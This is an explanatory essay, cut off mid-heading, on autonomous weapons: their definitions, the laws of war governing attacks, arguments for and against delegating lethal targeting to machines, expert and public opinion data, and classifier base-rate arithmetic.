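# Delegating lethal decisions to machines: whether an autonomous weapon can be trusted to choose as humans would accept

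## What is handed over to an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each attack. Such weapons are older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry against incoming missiles, entered service with the United States Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. Landmines, which explode under whoever steps on them, also fit the definition and are older still. Sensors and software can now recognise a wider range of objects. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a legal study from the University of Exeter, Sari (2026) expects autonomous targeting to spread as a result to more kinds of target and beyond the settings with few civilians where militaries have mostly used it so far.

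Critics call these weapons "killer robots", though they don't have to look like robots. The Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* lists their usual parts: a mobile platform, such as a drone, ship or ground vehicle; sensors that scan the surroundings; processors that classify what the sensors detect; and algorithms that start an attack when an allowable target appears. Whether people can trust such a weapon depends on which decisions they hand over to it.

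### Definitions by function

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force against it. The definition includes "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems", which a person can stop in mid-attack.

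The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation that promotes international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) has nearly the same wording as the directive but also explains what triggers the weapon. Once activated, the weapon uses sensors to detect heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals. It strikes when the readings match a target profile, a generalised description of the kind of thing to hit, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. None of this requires artificial intelligence. A simple mine's profile is a certain weight on a plate, so the ICRC treats mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, whereas the Pentagon excludes them from its directive.

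Another definition comes from the group of government experts that meets in Geneva under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its mandate now runs through 2028, according to the Turkish news channel Anews. The group's draft of June 2026, which Sari quotes, covers weapons and components that together can "identify, select, and engage a target" without the operator taking part in those steps. The experts debated for two years whether to include "identify", according to *Target Selection by Machines*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy. In September 2026 the group's chair said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever purpose its makers had in mind.

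A weapon still counts as autonomous when a person sets the terms of its search, as a person nearly always does. The *Rolling Text* (2025), an earlier draft from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons' Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (CCW GGE on LAWS), keeps a weapon in the category even if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. To "select" a target means to find a particular instance of a category that people chose. Hardly anyone in this debate supposes that the machine picks its own enemies.

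### One attack, from order to impact

Suppose a commander wants to keep enemy armour off a supply road and has a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that can circle over an area before it dives. Much of the targeting has already been done. In NATO's planning cycle, as Sari describes it, political leaders decide which sets of targets may be attacked, staff officers build a file on each candidate, and reviewers check that it is a lawful objective. The candidates that pass go onto a ranked list. Each stage narrows the pool of possible targets. An autonomous weapon takes over near the end of this process, and Sari expects that for the foreseeable future it will do only late tasks such as matching an object against a profile.

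The commander sets the area (say, ten kilometres of road), the period (the next two hours) and the target profile (the shape and heat pattern of a certain armoured vehicle). People make all of these choices, but engineers turned "armoured vehicle" into a set of measurable features long before the mission, and the commander may have only a rough idea of how they did it.

Then somebody activates the weapon. This is the last decision a person has to make, and it is a judgement that anything on this road that matches the profile during the next two hours is a legitimate target.

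The munition then searches by flying its pattern while its sensors register whatever is there. No one chooses which vehicle comes into range first; it depends on traffic, weather, terrain and the flight path.

The software then compares each reading with the profile. If it uses machine learning, it typically produces a score, and any score above a threshold counts as a match. People set the threshold beforehand, but only the software applies it to the vehicle now on the road. Features outside the profile do not affect the result, so a white flag or an ambulance stopped alongside will not prevent a match if the profile does not include it.

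When the munition finds a match, it dives. A supervisor can still call off the attack if they have a working link to the munition and notice a mistake in time. Otherwise, the people who launched it learn what it hit only afterwards, if at all.

When activating the weapon, the commander knows a description of the target but not the specific object. This is why the ICRC holds that the user cannot determine beforehand which person or object the weapon will hit, or the precise time and place of the strike. The commander does limit the area, so a weapon that works as designed will not hit a town fifty kilometres away. Within that area the target remains uncertain, and the facts can change while the munition is in the air. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army temporarily uses to move soldiers. The bus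 is a military objective while the soldiers are aboard, but not once it has returned to purely civilian use, even though its shape is the same.

There is some disagreement about whether the commander selected the target by choosing the category or the machine selected it by finding this particular vehicle. Sari thinks that neither identification nor selection is ever fully automatic, since both combine human and machine inputs, and that definitions should consider who did which part. That seems right, and it is also why people can learn little from the label "autonomous" alone about how much they have given up. A weapon that searches a strip of sea for five minutes and one that searches a city for a day can both meet the definition.

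### Neighbouring systems

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if a pilot watches the video and decides on each strike, even if the aircraft takes off, navigates and holds its course by itself. In the ICRC's view, neither these functions nor the ability to lock on to a target that a person has already chosen makes a weapon autonomous.

Homing munitions are harder to classify. A "fire-and-forget" missile flies to an area, switches on its seeker and steers itself into a target without further help. The Pentagon calls such a missile semi-autonomous so long as crews use tactics that make it likely that only their chosen targets are in front of the seeker when it switches on. Crews may choose an individual target or a "specific target group", meaning a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft. A model of tank does not count as a group. The UN chair made the same distinction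 between a formation that military personnel have identified and a class within which the system finds its own targets.

Even when people choose a group of targets, the machine can still choose which of them to attack. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes munitions in which a carrier releases smaller guided weapons over a concentration of targets, and each of these then selects one target and attacks it (CNAS, 2021). Someone has decided that the tanks in that place are the enemy's, but no one decides which tank each weapon hits. The Pentagon's test also depends partly on how people intend to use the weapon, while the UN chair's depends on what the weapon can do. A missile that could find a tank of the right type unaided, but that crews fire only at formations they have located, might therefore count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's test and autonomous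 under the UN chair's.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person, who decides whether to attack. Sari's examples include Project Maven, the American programme that detects and classifies objects in video and satellite imagery, and Habsora, an Israeli system that reportedly cross-references telephone, image and location data to suggest targets. Sari notes that some tools leave the substance of the decision to the operator, while others may reduce the operator's part to confirming what the software proposes.

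Public discussion often sorts these systems by a person's place in the "loop" of finding, deciding and firing. With a person *in the loop*, the weapon cannot attack until that person acts. With a person *on the loop*, it acts on its own while someone watches and can stop it. With people *out of the loop*, it runs without them after activation. Writers apply these labels inconsistently. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry, equates on-the-loop with "semi-autonomous", a term that the Pentagon reserves for weapons whose targets a person has chosen. The entry also classes the Phalanx and a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its zone as out of the loop, because no human can monitor and react at anything like the machine's speed, even though a person can switch the gun off. Under the US directive, a weapon built to let its crew break off an attack would be operator-supervised, which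 is close to what most people mean by on the loop. To judge what has been handed over, it is more useful to know whether a person picked the individual target and whether a person had time to stop the attack.

### The duties that apply to every attack

The law on attacks is the same whichever weapon an army uses. Its main written source is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but many of its rules also bind states as customary law.

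Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Article 48 states this basic rule, and Article 51 protects civilians from direct and indiscriminate attacks. Proportionality, also in Article 51, forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An attack on a lawful target can therefore still be unlawful. Under the precautions in Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, must choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

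The gap between activation and impact makes it hard to say when users must establish that a strike is lawful. The ICRC holds that they must be satisfied before activation that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, throughout the area and period of use, allowing for foreseeable changes. Sari instead reads the duty to verify as applying to the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it until the weapon has found that person or object. If Sari is right, part of this legal duty remains unmet when the software may be operating alone. The proportionality judgement is then also incomplete, because nobody can weigh civilian harm against the value of an unverified target.

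### Three weapons compared

The Phalanx gun searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target without operator input during the engagement. But the handover is narrow. The gun protects one ship at short range, and few harmless objects fly at a warship the way a missile does. Sailors accept it because a person would often be too slow, and the ship would probably be lost if the gun did not fire.

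A radar-hunting munition such as the Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, searches a much larger space. It patrols an area until it detects a radar's emissions, then dives on the source. Its users may not know which radar it will find, or where. They have some assurance that the target will be a military objective, since a military radar is, in legal terms, one "by nature" and is unlikely to become civilian between launch and strike. The ICRC regards the risk of hitting a protected object as significantly lower for such targets than for objects, like the bus, that are military only through their use. But a radar beside a block of flats can give off the same signal as one in open desert, so although the target profile largely separates military objects from civilian ones, it gives the user almost no information about whether a strike would be proportionate.

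The target profile of a drone that searches for people can match people who are not lawful targets. Soldiers, farmers and medics all have a human outline, body heat and a walking gait. Adding a uniform or a rifle to the profile would narrow the matches, but a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is protected by law and may still have both. This problem would remain even if the area were cleared of civilians. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violating the law, and it wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people outright.

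### What is in use in late 2026

The best-documented uses resemble the first two cases. According to the ICRC, militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships, and use most of them only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. The ICRC also reports a recent trend towards looser limits on where militaries may use these weapons and what they may target.

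Evidence for weapons that find and kill people unaided is much weaker. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told *New Scientist* that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, and a Ukrainian drone-maker described a weapon with no video link that would kill everything it found in a given area. Both have an interest in the product, and their claims remain unproven. An allegation that Russia used a fully autonomous weapon in an attack that killed three people in Ukraine is also unproven. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters, but its wording left unclear whether the drones were selecting targets themselves at the time. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people took part in a given attack. Footage of an explosion will rarely settle the question,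 because a strike that a pilot approved can look the same as one that nobody approved.

Figures for drones in general are no substitute for figures on autonomous ones. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, but the estimate does not separate piloted drones from autonomous ones.

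The same caution applies to the Autonomous Warfare Command that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on 30 September 2026. The published details do not show how many of its weapons will select targets without a person. Its task, according to a memo described in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" for the whole force. That could cover anything from a supply robot to a drone that picks its own targets. As of early December the command was still a plan. Vincent reports that a new unified command needs authorisation from Congress, that the Pentagon means to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and that the target for initial operating capability is 1 October 2027.

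## What would make a machine's choice acceptable

People can judge a weapon's choices by at least four standards. Under an *outcome standard*, a weapon is acceptable if it causes fewer wrongful deaths than human soldiers would on the same missions. A *legal standard* requires every attack to comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. A *commander's standard* requires the weapon to attack what the responsible commander would have attacked, knowing the same facts, and to hold off where the commander would have. A *process standard* concerns how people prepared the attack: what they checked, how they tested the weapon and what limits they set. If they did this properly, a bad result does not make their decision wrong.

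### One munition judged four ways

Take again the loitering munition that searches a supply road for armoured vehicles. Suppose (the figures are invented) that piloted drones would wrongly hit ten civilian vehicles in 1,000 attacks and the munition would hit six. The munition passes the outcome standard. But suppose all six were ambulances, and the army knew that the munition's target profile matched this type of ambulance as well as troop carriers. Sending the munition down a road that the ambulances use would then breach the duty to take precautions. The law applies to each attack, so the army cannot excuse an unlawful strike by pointing to the lives it saved elsewhere.

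An attack can also be lawful but not what the commander wanted. Suppose the munition finds an enemy troop carrier with no civilians nearby, but the carrier belongs to a column that the commander has decided to let go because its retreat will empty a town without a fight. Destroying the carrier is legal but ruins the plan. Wood and Rebera (2026) make the general point in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a targeting system may correctly identify combatants whom the law allows it to attack and still miss morally important reasons not to attack them. They argue that nobody can train a system on every factor that might bear on such a decision. Doing what the commander wants is also an inadequate standard, because a machine that faithfully copied a ruthless commander would meet it and break the law.

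Judging an attack by its process can give a different result from judging it by its outcome. A careful staff may test the weapon thoroughly, pick a road that civilians have avoided for weeks, keep a supervisor in contact with the weapon, and still kill a family that turned onto the road a minute before the strike. A reckless staff may launch an untested weapon into a busy town and, by luck, hit three tanks and nothing else. For human decisions, the law already leans towards process. Broude and Levy (2019) explain in *Outcome Bias and Expertise* that investigators must consider only the information that was available when the decision was made. That rule is hard to follow for somebody who knows how the attack ended.

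Each standard also needs its own evidence. The outcome standard requires long-run counts of wrongful deaths caused by machines and by soldiers on comparable missions. The legal standard requires the facts of each attack, and the process standard requires records of what people did beforehand. The commander's standard requires establishing what a person would have done in a situation they never saw.

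### Arkin's case for the machine

The best-known argument in favour of autonomous weapons relies on the outcome standard. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology and the author of *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), argues that they could eventually behave more ethically on the battlefield than soldiers do. His argument has roughly these steps:

- Soldiers kill civilians and commit atrocities partly out of fear, anger, frustration and revenge.
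- Engineers can build machines that have none of these emotions and no need to protect themselves.
- Well-designed machines could therefore obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and fewer civilians would die.

Arkin adds that if machines can do this, armies might have a moral duty to use them. He has also designed software meant to block unlawful attacks. But he does not expect a machine ever to be perfectly ethical in battle, and he writes that he is "not averse to a ban" if the goal of reducing civilian deaths cannot be achieved.

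Few people deny that soldiers commit abuses for the reasons he gives. Slashdot's *Ethical Killing Machines*, a discussion page, quotes a 2008 New York Times article on battlefield robot research, which cited a separate report on American soldiers and marines in Iraq. Fewer than half said troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and 17% said troops should treat all civilians as insurgents. These figures measure attitudes and do not show how many respondents mistreated anyone.

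Fear and revenge also explain only part of the harm. Danielson and colleagues (2024) ran five studies on another cause, the tendency to assume that unknown bystanders in a combat zone are enemies. People can make that assumption without being frightened or angry, and an engineer could build it into a machine as easily as leave it out. Other deaths result from errors made well before anyone fires. Even a weapon without emotions will attack the wrong house if the intelligence file names the wrong house. The legal scholar Marta Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS stands for autonomous weapons systems), describes how errors in data, communication, equipment and estimates of civilian harm compound one another.

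Some emotions also hold soldiers back. A soldier may spare someone out of pity or refuse to fire on a crowd. The viewpoint article *Military robotics and the robotics community's responsibility* includes the counterargument that militaries may be reluctant to give a robot the right to refuse an order. Replacing soldiers with robots that lack this right removes those who would commit a massacre out of rage, but also those who would refuse to take part in one ordered by a superior.

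Arkin is right that engineers can leave out fear, but bias is harder to remove, because people choose the data, label the examples and decide which features to use. Bo cites findings that facial-recognition software is far more accurate on men's faces than on women's, and generally better on lighter skin. She also describes targeting systems in which regularly changing phone numbers, combined with other indicators, can get a person classified as a combatant. A machine applying such a rule feels no hostility, but it carries out its designers' assumption about what combatants do. Leaving out self-preservation also depends on the owners being willing to lose the robot. Arkin argues that a robot has no right of self-defence, so it can take risks that a soldier would not, such as waiting to identify its target with more certainty. But an army that is short of drones may set them to shoot early.

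The weakest step is the inference that machines would therefore do better overall. They may lack soldiers' failings but have others, such as mistaking a man carrying a rake for a man carrying a rifle, an error that even a frightened nineteen-year-old would usually avoid. Finding out which failings kill more civilians would require measuring both. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller revived the comparison in 2023, adding cognitive biases to the list of human weaknesses, and Bo's article is a reply to him. She argues that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, which leaves nothing to compare a machine's error rate with. States have not agreed on what error rate to tolerate either. She notes that in medicine, people forgive errors by AI less readily than errors by humans. She also doubts that the comparison makes sense when most militaries plan to combine people and machines, which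 makes human and machine errors hard to separate.

A lower error rate might not mean fewer deaths. If the hypothetical munition wrongly hits six vehicles per 1,000 attacks instead of ten, but the army attacks twice as often because the weapon is cheap, the number of vehicles wrongly hit rises from ten to twelve. The same viewpoint article lists a lower threshold for going to war among its objections, and a war that would not otherwise have happened adds all of its deaths to the total.

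Arkin's argument is a good reason to find out whether machines can do better than soldiers, but it is not evidence that any existing weapon does, and Arkin does not claim it is. The argument is much easier to make for a gun that shoots at missiles than for a drone that searches a town for gunmen, because the drone would have to match what soldiers do well and also avoid what they do badly.

### The dignity argument

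Some critics would object to letting a machine kill people even if Arkin is right and it makes fewer mistakes than any soldier. Christof Heyns, a South African human-rights lawyer, raised this objection in his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council as special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. The philosopher Peter Asaro had published a related argument the year before in the *International Review of the Red Cross*.

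Their argument starts from the premise that every person keeps their dignity in war, even an enemy soldier who may lawfully be killed. Respecting that dignity requires a human to consider whether to take the person's life and to be able to decide against it. A machine cannot do this because it does not understand what death is or why someone might deserve mercy. A person killed by a machine's decision is therefore wronged, even if the attack was lawful and the machine made no error. Asaro puts more emphasis on procedure. He argues that a killing is arbitrary unless a human has judged it, much as a sentence would be arbitrary if no judge had considered the case.

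The usual reply is that an artillery gunner fires at a grid square twenty kilometres away and never sees the people the shell kills. Their deaths are no more dignified than those of people killed by a drone that picked them out itself, yet few opponents of autonomous weapons would ban artillery. A soldier killed by an enemy who hates him has not received much respect either. If respect requires someone to consider each victim, most killing in modern war does not meet that requirement.

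A defender of the dignity argument can answer that somebody decided to shell that square at that moment and could have decided not to. But somebody also decided to send the munition down the road. Wood and Rebera go further, arguing that machines cannot decide anything because they only execute processes that people gave them. On that view, a human decision lies behind every death by autonomous weapon, as it does with artillery, and the complaint has to be about how little the person knew when deciding. That complaint is legitimate, but it is a matter of degree, and it applies fully to landmines, which are much cruder than the systems that worry most critics of artificial intelligence.

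Robert Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) separates automatic systems such as the Phalanx from systems complex enough that people might have to guess at the "reasons" for what they do. He accepts that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, but argues that respect for an enemy requires a relation between people, and that such a system breaks it. But a distant gunner may not have that relation with the people being shelled either.

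The two sides disagree most deeply about whether dignity is a limit or one consideration among others. If it is a limit, like the ban on torture, no number of lives saved can justify using the machine, but if it can be outweighed, the lives saved matter a great deal. If human crews would kill ten bystanders on a certain road and machines would kill six, someone who rejects the machines on grounds of dignity has to justify four more deaths, probably against the wishes of the people who would die. They might argue that accepting the machines would change how armies regard human life everywhere, but that is a prediction about consequences and needs evidence. The artillery reply refutes the claim that every acceptable killing in war involves someone considering the victim, but it does not show that removing people still further from the victim is harmless.

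The argument also barely applies to weapons that attack missiles or unmanned aircraft. It applies most strongly to weapons that target people, which the ICRC wants states to prohibit.

### How far people agree with one another

The commander's standard uses human judgement to assess the machine. The legal standard also depends on human judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as "excessive" civilian harm. Relying on human judgement works well only if competent people judge the same attack in much the same way. *Unreliable Protection*, a 2020 article by De Wijze, Statman and colleagues in the *European Journal of International Law*, tests whether they do. Three of the researchers, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, had already described the experiment at length in Hebrew in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (2019).

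The 1,483 participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each read about two attacks in a war, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small air base. They also read that no less harmful way of gaining the same advantage existed, so that they would not confuse proportionality with necessity. For each attack, they first said whether the target was legitimate. Those who said yes could then answer that the attack was permissible only if no civilians died, almost regardless of how many died, or up to a number of civilian deaths that they had to name. They could also decline to judge.

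The researchers varied some details that should make no difference. They changed the order of the two attacks and described them as either past or future. They also asked some participants about an attack that would kill 30 civilians, to see whether the number would shift their answers towards 30.

Most experts accepted the headquarters as a legitimate target, including 91% of the academics and 97% of the officers, compared with 74% of the public. Most experts also avoided the two extreme answers, while the public divided fairly evenly among the three. On average, the experts accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the principle of proportionality implies, but the numbers they gave were far apart. The table shows the greatest number of civilian deaths accepted by participants who named a number.

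| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median | Air base: middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50–500 | 50 | 15–100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30–200 | 50 | 20–100 |
| American public | 47.5 | 10–100 | 40 | 12–100 |

A few very large answers outside these ranges pulled the academics' mean for the headquarters up to 2,027. As a rough test of agreement, Statman and colleagues asked whether the middle half of a group's answers covered a range no wider than the group's median. None of the expert groups, split by nationality, passed. Academics from outside the United States came closest, with a range 1.15 times their median for the headquarters, compared with 5.43 times for American officers. Nationality accounted for some of the differences, but an academic's discipline and an officer's combat experience did not. Americans named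 higher numbers and disagreed more among themselves, while Israeli officers accepted fewer deaths. The mention of 30 deaths swayed the academics and the public, but the researchers found no such effect among the officers.

Trained officers would disagree about whether an autonomous weapon should attack the headquarters if the attack could reasonably be expected to kill 100 civilians. At least a quarter of the officers who gave a number would have stopped at 30 or fewer deaths, and at least a quarter would have accepted 200 or more. What the responsible commander would have chosen therefore depends on who the commander is. Nobody can calculate the weapon's error rate on cases like this, because there is no agreed set of right answers.

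Human judgement can still serve as a benchmark in extreme cases. The researchers think experts can reliably recognise plainly excessive harm, so a machine that killed hundreds of civilians to destroy one lorry would fail by almost anyone's standard. The high agreement on legitimate targets is also encouraging, although the scenarios specified what the targets were, and a weapon would have to work that out from its sensors.

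Giving answers within the human range does not by itself make a machine acceptable. When officers disagree, their different judgements affect different attacks, but a number written into software would apply to every attack until somebody changed it. Whoever chose that number would be setting policy for the whole army. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, told the Israel Democracy Institute, for *Study Reveals*, that nobody can say what coefficient converts military value into a permitted number of civilian deaths. Programmers would have to supply one anyway, or leave the judgement to people.

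The experiment may overstate the disagreement somewhat. Participants had to come up with a number from short written descriptions, which officers do not normally do. The jurist Mordechai Kremnitzer, in a reply printed with the Hebrew report, thinks that part of the spread comes from the vagueness of the rule, conflicting moral intuitions and different estimates of how much military advantage the attacks would bring. Politics may also play a part. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), an experiment on targeted killings with 331 legal experts, proportionality judgements varied with the relevant facts but also correlated strongly with the experts' ideological preferences.

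Amichai Cohen, a lawyer who also replied to the study, concludes that the law should focus on process. In his view, its drafters left "excessive" vague on purpose, and protection comes mostly from duties of care: to gather intelligence, plan to reduce harm, warn civilians where possible, leave the decision to whoever knows most about its likely effects, and investigate afterwards. He notes that the few people international courts have convicted over proportionality had not taken all the precautions, and that no court has convicted anyone for excessive harm alone.

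The process standard is the most practical of the four because people can check whether an army performed these duties even when they disagree about the acceptable number of deaths. Most of the duties fall on people whatever weapon they use. The exception is the duty to leave the decision to whoever knows most, because an autonomous weapon makes the final match using only its sensor data and profile. A weakness of the process standard is that a staff could complete every step conscientiously and still approve 500 deaths. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, turns instead to virtue ethics, which judges decisions by the character of those who make them. Software has no character, so this approach has to judge the people who decide to use it.

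### Whose acceptance counts

A commander, a voter and a villager living beside a supply road can all reasonably ask whether an autonomous weapon is acceptable, but they have different things to lose. The commander needs a weapon that carries out the plan and does not hit friendly troops. The voter helps pay for the weapon and shares some responsibility for its use, but mostly sees the results on a screen. The villager had no say in the decision and could be killed by mistake. Commanders' trust is necessary because they will not use a weapon they cannot rely on, but it is weak evidence that the villager has reason to accept the risk.

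The best recent evidence on public opinion comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). Between 28 January and 2 March 2026, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 internet users for the study, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Three did not involve lethal force directly: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and steering drones that jam communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

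In all nine countries, respondents rated the fully autonomous system lowest. The table shows average ratings for the three lethal uses in four of those countries. The last column shows how strongly respondents agreed, also on a scale from 1 to 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

| Country | Identifies air-strike targets | Suggests attack options | Destroys enemy units without human intervention | "Never without human control" |
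|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |

The autonomous system's average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. Average ratings were lower for a system that carried out attacks than for one that suggested them, by between about 0.3 points in Italy and 0.65 in Germany. That drop is a sixth to a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, so it was small compared with the differences between respondents. Roughly a quarter to a third of respondents in these four countries did not rate the autonomous system.

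The last column is hard to reconcile with the one before it. People agreed very strongly that machines should never decide over life and death, yet gave a middling score to a machine that does. The question's wording probably explains part of this. Respondents read about a *defence* system that destroys "enemy units", so they were rating a machine that, as described, never hits a civilian. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition. Many respondents may sincerely hold the principle but make an exception when their own side is under attack.

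The belief that AI benefits society was the strongest predictor of support across all six uses (standardised coefficient 0.63), while moral opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no association with support (−0.02). In an unplanned analysis of the autonomous system alone, moral opposition was associated with lower support (−0.17), but this association was much weaker than that of belief in AI's benefits (0.74). Respondents who worried more about AI's risks were, unexpectedly, slightly more favourable, perhaps because they expected rival countries to use it. Because everyone answered only once, these associations don't show what caused what. They do suggest that support for these weapons could shift with people's opinions of chatbots and other everyday software, though those opinions are a poor guide to whether a munition can recognise an ambulance.

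The survey left out Ukraine and other active conflict zones, so it contains little about the people most likely to be near such a weapon when it searches. To take those people's position into account, Kremnitzer suggests that before planners judge how many enemy civilians an attack may kill, they ask how many of their own civilians they would accept losing if the enemy attacked them for a similar advantage. An army could judge an error rate the same way, by asking whether it would consider the munition acceptable if the enemy flew it over a road its own people use.

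## Whether a machine can apply the rules on who may be attacked

To meet the legal standard, engineers have to turn the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions into calculations a computer can perform during a mission. Missing information is often a bigger obstacle than limited computing power, because many of the facts that determine whether an attack is lawful never reach the weapon.

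### Recognising a tank and judging a person

Finding a tank is an object recognition problem. A tank's hull, turret, tracks and heat pattern look much the same wherever it goes, engineers can collect thousands of pictures of tanks, and nearly every tank in a war zone is a military objective.

Whether the law allows an attack on a person often depends on the person's status, which may not be visible. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out the rule for civilians, who lose their protection only while they are directly taking part in the fighting. A farmer who buries a mine beside a road at dawn is a lawful target while he does it, but generally not at noon, when he is working his field in the same clothes and perhaps with the same shovel. Direct participation also means specific involvement in hostile acts, as opposed to the general conduct of the war. Two women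 carrying boxes may therefore look alike on camera, but one who bakes bread for a militia keeps her protection, while one who carries ammunition to its gunners at the front probably loses it for as long as she does so.

A soldier can also stop being a lawful target. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is too badly wounded to defend himself, provided he does nothing hostile and does not try to escape. A classifier could learn to recognise raised hands, but soldiers also surrender by dropping a rifle, waving a shirt or calling out, and a thermal camera cannot detect a shout. A soldier lying on the ground might be asleep or taking aim, in which case the law allows an attack on him, or unconscious from his wounds, in which case the law forbids it.

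A small simulation suggests that AI models recognise targets less reliably when shape is not enough to tell them apart. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026), AI models that accept images directed four defending robots against up to four approaching objects. Each object had a 70% chance of being a hostile drone, and a 15% chance each of being a bird or a civilian drone. The model received a picture of each object. Over 240 games, the three models between them sent a robot after a bird at most once. Each of them sent robots after civilian drones dozens of times or more, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 134 times in 80 games. The models reassigned the robots every three or five simulated seconds, so one misidentified drone could count several times. The task was also easier than a real one, with still pictures and no sensor noise, and a civilian drone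 may at least have a colour or markings that distinguish it.

### The same classifier in a town and at the front

The share of a classifier's matches that are correct depends on both its accuracy and how common lawful targets are in the area it searches.

Suppose a drone is looking for fighters in a district of 1,000 people, 20 of whom are fighters. Its classifier is right 95% of the time, for fighters and civilians alike. It flags 19 of the 20 fighters, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 civilians, which is 49 people. Only 19 of the 68 people flagged, or 28%, are fighters. If the drone attacked everyone it flagged, it would hit about five civilians for every two fighters.

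The share of flagged people or objects that are lawful targets is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the proportion of people or objects in the area that are lawful targets, *d* is the proportion of lawful targets that the classifier detects, and *f* is the proportion of everything else that it wrongly flags. In the table, *d* is 95% and *f* is 5% for every area, so only *p* varies.

| Area searched | Lawful targets per 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged that are lawful targets |
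|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabited district | 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Evenly mixed area | 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| Area where nearly everything is military | 980 | 931 | 1 | 99.9% |

The same software would be a disaster in the district, but it makes one wrong match in 932 where nearly everything is a military object. This helps to explain why militaries have mostly kept autonomous weapons to places with few civilians. An overview by GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, likewise describes demilitarised zones as relatively straightforward, moving front lines as harder, and cities as the hardest. It also claims that autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in complex urban areas. That is plausible, but the overview gives no error rates, and it lists two of its five example systems, the Switchblade and Shahed-136 drones, as having a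 human in the loop.

The classifier would have to mistakenly flag only about one civilian in 1,000, a fiftyfold improvement, for 95% of the people it flags in the district to be fighters. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and there is a great deal of doubt when the chance that someone is a fighter is only 28%. These figures hold only if the classifier stays as accurate in combat as it was in testing, and changed conditions can easily make it less accurate.

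The arithmetic applies to people as well, so a sniper with the same error rates and no other evidence would do just as badly. But a sniper who has watched a street all morning usually has other evidence, such as which house a man came out of and who greeted him. A machine would need similar evidence to do better than the table shows.

### Why "excessive" has no unit

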